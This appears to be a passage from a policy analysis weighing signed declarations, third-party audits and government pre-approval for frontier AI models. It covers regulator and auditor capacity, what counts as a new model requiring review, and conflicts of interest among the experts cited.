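Audits and pre-approval both lose much of their advantage over a signed statement if outsiders remain poor at detecting false declarations, although a veto under pre-approval would still stop models that fail testing. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to develop this ability in stages, with the ability to catch skilled deception coming last. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator even knows which harms to test for.

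Government capacity matters most to those who want a veto or a government evaluator. Khan thinks there are few enough developers to manage. RAND's cases suggest that legislatures often create a duty and then fail to fund it. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI has substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart.

The supply of private auditors matters in the same way to supporters of audits. Illinois will test that supply in 2028, when every large developer must have an auditor with access to technical expertise. If the same two or three firms do all the work, or accounting firms do it without AI specialists, Khan's doubts will look justified.

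A three-month review is unworkable if every new model needs one and new models arrive every few weeks, but it is practical if most releases are small changes to a model that testers have already examined. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should trigger one, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a new model.

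External testers of frontier models know what access they got and how long the work took, and their reports on those points are good evidence. Their predictions about how a whole regime would perform are much weaker evidence, because nobody has imposed compulsory audits or pre-approval on a frontier developer. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 and RAND's ratings are guesses.

The experts aren't independent of one another, either. Five of the 14 people who wrote the paper on compliance reviews also worked on the paper about assurance levels, and four helped write the Carnegie report, so agreement among these works counts for less than three separate opinions. Some experts also have a stake in the question. Several people who worked on the assurance levels belong to organisations that evaluate AI models and might win business if the law required audits. Since working on the Carnegie report, one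 of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Opinions that run against the speaker's interest or position deserve more weight. Supporters of audits say audits able to expose determined fraud aren't feasible yet, and defenders of SB 53 say the law needs stronger verification. Anthropic has asked governments to create the power to hold back models, although it could lose money every time an agency used that power on one of its own. A large company may also find such a regime easier to cope with than a smaller rival would, however.
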